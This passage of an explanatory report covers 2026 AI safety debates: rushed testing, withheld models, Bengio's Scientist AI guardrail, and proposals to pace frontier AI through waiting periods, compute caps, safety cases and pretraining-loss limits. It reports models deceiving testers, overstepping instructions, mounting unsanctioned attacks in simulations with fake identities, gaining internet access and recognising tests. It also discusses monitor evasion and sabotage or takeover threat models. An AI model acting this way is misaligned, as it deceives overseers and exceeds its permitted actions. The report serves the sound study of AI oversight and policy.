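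Critics also complain that launch dates shorten testing. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of a successor, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests faster. Automation probably has sped up many tests, but it helps less with the slow work of noticing behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

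David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson had overseen the writing of 12 launch safety reports and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for models with dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's central charge that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power and aviation by planning slowly and building in so many layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

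Robinson also attacks iterative deployment itself. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson calls it trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Robinson adds that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The second point is more important, because aviation also learned from its failures, and a society can tolerate periodic failures if they stay small.

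OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Only the last assurance addresses Robinson's complaint about speed, and it includes no schedule or threshold that an outsider could check.

The Hugging Face attack, which Robinson cites, is imperfect evidence against selling products. It happened during testing, and a key part was played by a model that OpenAI never meant to sell and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Slower launches alone would not have prevented the attack. But hurry inside the company may have contributed, and that is hard to separate from a product schedule.

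Revenue also attracts investors and rivals. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot. Google already had capable language models and might well have released a chatbot eventually, but ChatGPT's success determined when it did. Outside investment also makes it harder for a company to slow down. Bengio counts shareholders and profit among the real constraints on chief executives who say they would like to be more careful.

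The subtlest complaint is that companies come to judge safety work by whether it helps the next model ship. In the October appeal, Bengio writes that safety efforts are not slowing the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Some alignment research doesn't conflict with that goal. For InstructGPT, which came before ChatGPT, OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train a model to follow instructions. OpenAI counts this as progress on alignment, and it also made the technology much easier to sell. A study of whether a future model might deceive its testers doesn't help sales in this way, and a worrying result could delay a launch.

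Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described how this can affect what a company publishes. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence. Kokotajlo had already left and was speculating about why others had resigned, so this account gives only one side. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

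### Models that companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up a finished product for the sake of safety in 2026, so commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, were delayed by four months. Restrictions continued after that. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that on 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and reserved the new Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had chosen.

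The delay shows that a company will give up sales to prevent misuse. It is weaker evidence that a company would do the same over misalignment, because the main fear was what people would do with the models. Restricting the release also makes the sudden jump less of a problem, since the chosen organisations can repair their software before attackers get similar tools, but it lets a private company decide who gets the most powerful AI.

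OpenAI faced much the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and it expanded its safety tests. By 1 September it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model reached the critical level. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use and released Astra two days later, but withheld its most advanced cyber abilities from the public.

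The next decision was harder to explain as good business. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model's alignment results were bad because it deceived more readily than its predecessors and more often overstepped its instructions to get a task done (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

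OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and was about to hold its annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. This is better evidence against the critics than the Mythos delay, because a company dropped a product over the model's own behaviour and a rival stood to gain. OpenAI dropped the product about ten weeks after Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, when another incident would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI.

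Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to make it. Companies that trail the leaders have even stronger reasons to ignore such results, and no regulator would have stopped them. The tests also did not settle which models were fit for sale. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier Astra, already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so nobody knows how far the result applies to real use.

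OpenAI also kept the underlying model, saying it would build future versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the faults. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use by December, so the public went without an upgrade for two months at most.

A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally, including to develop better AI. Anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI will care more about rules for that internal use. In August, for example, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and requires a model to pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. A developer that sells nothing could adopt all of these safeguards and would need them just as much.

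A company that uses stronger models than it sells also creates a gap between what its models can do and what the public knows they can do, which iterative deployment was supposed to prevent. OpenAI can reduce this gap by describing its unreleased models in detail, but the public is then relying on the company's reports rather than on direct experience.

### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Without product launches to manage, they expected to work on safety and capabilities together, free from short-term commercial pressure.

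The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the following spring, at a valuation of $32 billion, before it had any revenue. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap in research computing power between the company and its larger rivals is smaller than the difference in their funding, because the rivals spend much of their money on running products for customers and on engineers and sales staff. This is a fair reply to the claim that only sales can pay for serious research. But the investors still expect a return, so the company has only postponed the commercial pressure.

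Safe Superintelligence also faced pressure from competitors. Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

In the same interview Sutskever sounded less sure of the original plan. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, but he could imagine changing course if superintelligence took a long time to build, or because it would be good for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, even on the straight-shot path. He argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong, and he saw no reason for AGI to be different. The founder of the best-funded attempt to avoid products had therefore accepted much of the case for iterative deployment, though not the case for competing in the market along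 the way.

Safe Superintelligence is also more exposed than OpenAI to the objection about sudden jumps. If its plan worked, outsiders would have nothing to examine until the company had built superintelligence, which could be extremely dangerous. Selling nothing removes one source of bad incentives, but it also leaves no customers to learn from.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero has no shareholders. Bengio has also given it a different technical aim, because he thinks the usual way of training AI is the source of the danger. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Later training rewards it for answers that people like, which can teach it to please them or to cheat. Companies then patch the bad behaviour they find. Bengio calls this a game of cat and mouse, and expects it to get harder as models learn to recognise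 tests.

His alternative is called Scientist AI. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to judge how likely a statement is to be true. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a podcast interview with a summary, describes a design that goes roughly like this:

1. Developers take much the same text that companies use now and label it. Mathematical proofs, the outputs of programs and scientific measurements count as facts. Other text counts only as something that somebody said.
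2. The model learns to explain why people said those things. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.
3. When someone asks about a claim, the model gives the probability that it is true, along with a measure of how far to trust that figure.
4. The model can then act as a guardrail for another AI. When an agent proposes an action, the model estimates P(harm | action, context), the probability of harm given that action in that situation. If the figure is too high, the system blocks the action.
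5. Eventually the same model could run an agent of its own, by estimating which actions would probably achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal.

Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, illustrates the labelling with a job candidate who tells an interviewer, "I agree with you." An ordinary model learns to produce sentences like that one. A Scientist AI would record that the candidate said it, then assess whether the candidate really agreed or just wanted the job. Bengio compares today's models to actors and his own to a psychologist, who tries to understand people without imitating or pleasing them.

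The guardrail depends on the idea that a system can forecast harm without having goals, just as a weather model can predict a storm without any preference about the weather. If the idea is right, a company could have a highly capable monitor with no motive to deceive it. At present, the company must choose between weak monitors, which a strong agent may outwit, and strong ones, which might themselves be deceptive.

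Bengio says he has worked out mathematical conditions under which the chance of such a system doing harm of its own accord becomes vanishingly small. He had not published the mathematics when the interview was recorded in April 2026. The guarantee would not cover deliberate misuse, and it would apply only to models trained this way from the start. LawZero is training small models this way and plans to compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It is also retraining existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which tests the idea faster but gives up the guarantee.

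Critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. Turning the predictor into an agent looks especially difficult, because an agent that searches many possible actions for the one with the best predicted result will tend to find cases where the predictor is wrong. A measure of the model's uncertainty would help if it stayed reliable in situations unlike the training data. Bengio believes that the same kind of mathematics covers agents, but he describes that work as more recent.

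The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why the companies hadn't invested in a Scientist AI if, as Bengio thinks, it might reason better than current models. Bengio answered that they had not seen the mathematics and were so absorbed in short-term competition that they made only small changes to their existing methods. If so, this is another drawback of product competition, because a company under pressure to ship has little time for an approach that could take years to produce results. Wiblin's doubt is still reasonable, because these companies have spent heavily on uncertain research before and may have judged this idea unpromising.

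Public money gives LawZero some independence from this competition. By the spring of 2026 it had raised about $35 million from donors, and Canada and Germany have since committed much more. Bengio also wants governments involved because he now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. He wants a coalition of countries to share control of the strongest systems, and he suggests that middle powers such as Canada and Britain could overtake the leading companies by competing on safety. But a government that funds LawZero for this reason will want results, which could put LawZero under a milder form of the pressure it was set up to avoid.

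The most serious objection is that all this will come too late. A Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions, and Bengio says LawZero has a plan to raise the money but doesn't have it yet. In April he said it would take a year or two of faster engineering to make the case for the design. Asked what would happen if that was not fast enough, he replied that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying justified trying, and that it would be foolish to rely on a single approach. His reply is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't make the work more likely to be finished in time.

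The guardrail could be in use sooner than the agent, because a company could add it to the AI it already runs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would have to install it and accept that it would sometimes block their products' actions.

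## Keep building, but slow down together

A company that holds back its own models loses ground to rivals that don't. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research.

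The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, so that the option exists if people come to need it. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they named no speed or starting date. Someone who thinks today's speed is fine could sign as insurance, which helps explain why the list includes people as senior as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single participant is willing to leave. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

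The AI Futures Project offered some designs within days. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a given country or in the world. A pause is therefore an extreme form of pacing, and a temporary pause is the first of the paper's four options. The companies use the word for something milder. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

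The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the same distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Leicht calls it a blunder to stop AI and restart it later from a worse position, and describes pacing as choosing a speed and adjusting it according to how well institutions are coping. But Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed, and supporters can promise benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. The details of each proposed limit therefore matter a good deal.

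### What Amodei proposes

Amodei thinks that slowing down by a year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided the companies spend the extra time on alignment. He argues that today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive, cheat and hack well enough for researchers to learn from them how such behaviour arises. He expects progress to feel fast even with the slowdown.

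His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it is keeping its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

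Anthropic could take the first step alone, and did. The second step is the heart of pacing, and in September Amodei said little about how the limits would work. In November he suggested five principles for a federal law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes through them from the AI Futures Project's point of view:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
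- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

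The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

Amodei also wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points. These positions are an improvement on Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

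The AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Amodei is about how long to slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development rather than one or two, and so would probably require a deal with China. If that is right, Amodei's domestic measures are useful mainly as preparation for a longer slowdown.

### What Altman and Brockman propose

Amodei wants to limit how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far it gets ahead of people. The blogger Manton Reece noticed this difference on the day both essays appeared. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's first principle, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.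 The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

Altman and Brockman are in one respect more cautious than Amodei. Good alignment would remove most of his reasons for going slowly, but it would not by itself satisfy them. They also write that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, in the essay OpenAI published on 30 November.

Their second principle is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence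 than lose control of it. Until someone sets a threshold, outsiders can hardly hold the company to that promise.

### Waiting periods

Suppose a company's model A helps to build a better model, B. Without a rule, B can start work on its successor, C, the same day. Under a waiting period, B may not work on C for a fixed time. The company can study B during that time, but only older models may help with C.

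Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips run more efficiently, which he doesn't object to. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

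The AI Futures Project has suggested longer periods, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave nine months as their best guess. One of their reasons, which has little to do with speed, is that allowing only older models to do AI research would delay the point at which a misaligned model might be able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The rule's main technical weakness is that companies improve their models in many small steps. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to decide how large an improvement triggers the rule. A company might also make several upgrades that are each too small to trigger it.

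Breaches would also be hard to detect. A company could run its newest model on unmonitored chips and pass the results to its researchers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every restriction on AI research has this problem, including rules that don't mention computing power. To confirm that a model isn't doing research, an auditor has to know how the company is using its chips.

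### Caps on computing power for AI research

A more direct way to slow research is to limit the computing power that goes into it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, weighting them by the power of the chips. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

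In their illustration, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. Under the cap, that research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. Safety research and monitoring for misuse also grow. The company can keep all its chips and sell more of its product, which makes a cap easier for a business to accept than a halt.

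Classifying research is the difficult part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This keeps companies from passing off capability research as safety research, but it would also count some alignment research of the kind that produced InstructGPT, because that work made models more useful. The August proposal avoided this judgement. It would have reserved at least 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and required companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then have little reason to hide valuable capability research in that share, since its rivals could read it.

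Companies could also cheat by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version on the proposal's website, that basic auditing would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, well above its limit.

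A cap set as a percentage also rises as a company buys more chips, and companies are buying them very quickly. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) mentions a version that avoids this by fixing the limit at a tenth of what companies were spending on computing at the end of 2026. Even a fixed limit would restrict companies less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

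Researchers also disagree about where computing power should go. Larsen and Dean would take it from capability research and give most of it to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and considers moving some from customers to safety research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. If those models would be valuable enough to customers, taking computing power from them now sacrifices less value.

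In Gan's main case, safety research funded this way and concentrated early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. This result challenges the case for slowing down, but it depends on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks alignment needs years of human thought would put different numbers into the model and get a stronger case for delay.

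### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Waiting periods and caps apply to dangerous and harmless models alike. Safety cases are meant to distinguish between them. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a particular model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. A company whose model reached a certain level of capability would have to convince outside auditors that its safety case was sound, and stop if it couldn't.

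A maximum level of risk would be the most efficient kind of limit if it worked. Lifland and colleagues called it their best guess at the ideal system because it would reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one that was ten times less efficient. Their example was a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month, which would allow about 11 percent over a year. They also warned that the system would need long preparation and that a malicious or incompetent government could easily abuse it.

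Westover, also of the AI Futures Project, argues against relying on safety cases now. One reason is that nobody knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous development.

The other main reason is that the system takes effect too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Meanwhile, thieves could steal the company's research and use it without any safety case. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other companies and countries than slowing down today.

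Westover adds that the rule would discourage companies from running revealing tests, because an agent that attacked something during a test would damage the company's safety case. This is a serious problem because researchers learned a great deal from the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test.

These are good reasons not to use safety cases alone, but weaker reasons to abandon them, because the other limits also need judgements about risk. Somebody has to decide whether a waiting period should last 14 days or nine months, and when it is safe to raise a cap. Westover accepts that risk assessment should help set the pace, and mainly objects to waiting for a mature science of it before slowing down.

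### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on a single number. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers test it on text it has not seen and calculate its average error:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

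Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know what they will be.

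*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central part of the proposal, in which developers would commit not to train models below an agreed loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested.

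The measure's advantages are that it is continuous, does not depend on exam questions that models soon master, and reflects better research methods as well as bigger computers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR researcher, speaking personally, who called it much better than computing power for this reason.

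#### The bend in the curve

The figures caused almost as much discussion as the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

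The obvious worry is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei says it has. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the company was using up a backlog, and the steep part of the line should not last.

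Mowshowitz's reading of the data is consistent with that. In his view, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. He still thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve might be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small.

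Broader indices of AI capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. OpenAI's pretraining has clearly improved much faster this year, but data from one company's 13 models can't show how much of the improvement is due to AI doing the research.

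#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for doing well. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

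Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. They could alter their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. Or they could focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a further point from Anthropic's reply, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

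Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring these would close some of the gaps, but it would also require the kind of tests that loss was supposed to replace.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives them a lower loss per token. A simple limit would make them look closer to it than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared dataset would fix this, and outsiders could assemble such a dataset fairly easily.

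Knowing where to set the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, remarked in a reaction reproduced in Mowshowitz's post that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit of 0.70 might come long before anything dangerous appears, or slightly after.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes one way a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. If the company trained a model never to produce the letter Z, the model would give every token containing Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones exist, and honest companies may disagree about what counts as cheating.

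They also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in place. If developers keep discovering better methods but may not use them, a company that broke the rule or anyone who stole the methods could catch up very quickly. Waiting periods also create an overhang by leaving a company with capable models that it may not yet use for research, and caps do so by leaving it with computing power that it could quickly move back to capability research. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

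They favour the limit anyway, because a temporary delay still helps unless catching up afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and because companies could extend a working standard to cover later training. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes a loss limit for a complete limit.

### How much time each limit would buy

The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the delay from several of these measures. Lifland's figures use two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimate for a cap on research computing comes from Larsen and Dean, who describe it as rough.

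| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| Cap of 15 percent on computing power for capability research | About a year, for the intelligence explosion as a whole | No separate estimate |

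A 14-day waiting period achieves more than postponing one model by six weeks because the wait applies repeatedly. While the rule is in force, the AI doing the research is at least two weeks out of date, so full automation comes about two weeks late. The delay grows because slower research holds up each new model, which then starts contributing to research later. By the second milestone, the delay is roughly twice the length of the wait.

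A delay to one run happens only once, and the company's staff and AI systems keep running experiments in the meantime. They can use what they learn when the postponed run starts, and in the model they make up nearly all the lost time. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of two or three days lost is slightly too low.

A cap has a much larger effect because it cuts the research itself. Even so, Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to establish a more durable agreement.

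The estimates for waiting periods are generous in other ways. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only significantly better models, so companies could still use smaller improvements immediately. All the waiting-period figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

These estimates also depend on what drives AI progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI's own research to become the main source of further progress, which makes restrictions on that research look effective. If the supply of chips mattered more than the skill of the researchers, a waiting period would achieve less, and postponing a large training run might achieve more. The project would prefer an immediate pause, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate what milder measures can do. The table's ranking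 of the measures is more reliable than its estimates in days.

### What companies have done alone

OpenAI delayed its frontier training after the Hugging Face incident and slowed down two other times in the late summer and autumn. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It lasted eleven days and followed a containment failure, so it looks more like a factory shutdown after an accident than a decision about how fast AI should advance.

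Anthropic's delay was closer to deliberate pacing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no particular security incident had prompted the decision.

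The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. That makes it more a safety measure than a slowdown, but it is still useful, because a model that is better aligned and harder to steal is worth having even if it arrives at almost the same time.

The 14-day waiting period is likely to have more effect on speed, if Anthropic keeps to it. Amodei admits that it is much shorter than the period he wants the law to require. He argues that it still stops a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and gives people time to study the new model first. Reece agrees that it would limit the recursive part of self-improvement. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and likes that it would give companies practice in using waiting periods.

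Each company chose its own measure and how long to keep it. Altman has explained to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted a "reality check" about getting every developer to agree on one. By early December, OpenAI was backing limits on loss, and Anthropic was backing a waiting period and several other measures.

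### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Even with an agreed method, American antitrust law would make a joint limit risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to delay better models, a court could treat that as an agreement to withhold better products from customers.

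Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe structures. The court held that an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a very similar argument.

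A company may, however, slow down on its own and say so publicly. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as limits that each developer could adopt individually. But a careful company most wants to promise that it will slow down if its rivals do, because that condition protects it from being left behind. OpenAI states the same reason for wanting shared rules. The more these promises depend on one another, the more they look like an agreement.

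Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle. If it imposed a waiting period or a cap, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a pact. It could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust rules. A reassuring letter from the Justice Department would help less, because customers and state governments can bring their own antitrust cases. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could take place under the White House accord, in which companies agreed to develop safety standards, but that accord does not change the Sherman Act.

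Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the meantime, the companies can probably work together on how to measure a model's loss or audit its use of chips with little legal risk. Agreeing on the point at which all of them must stop would be much riskier.

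## Stop first, then negotiate

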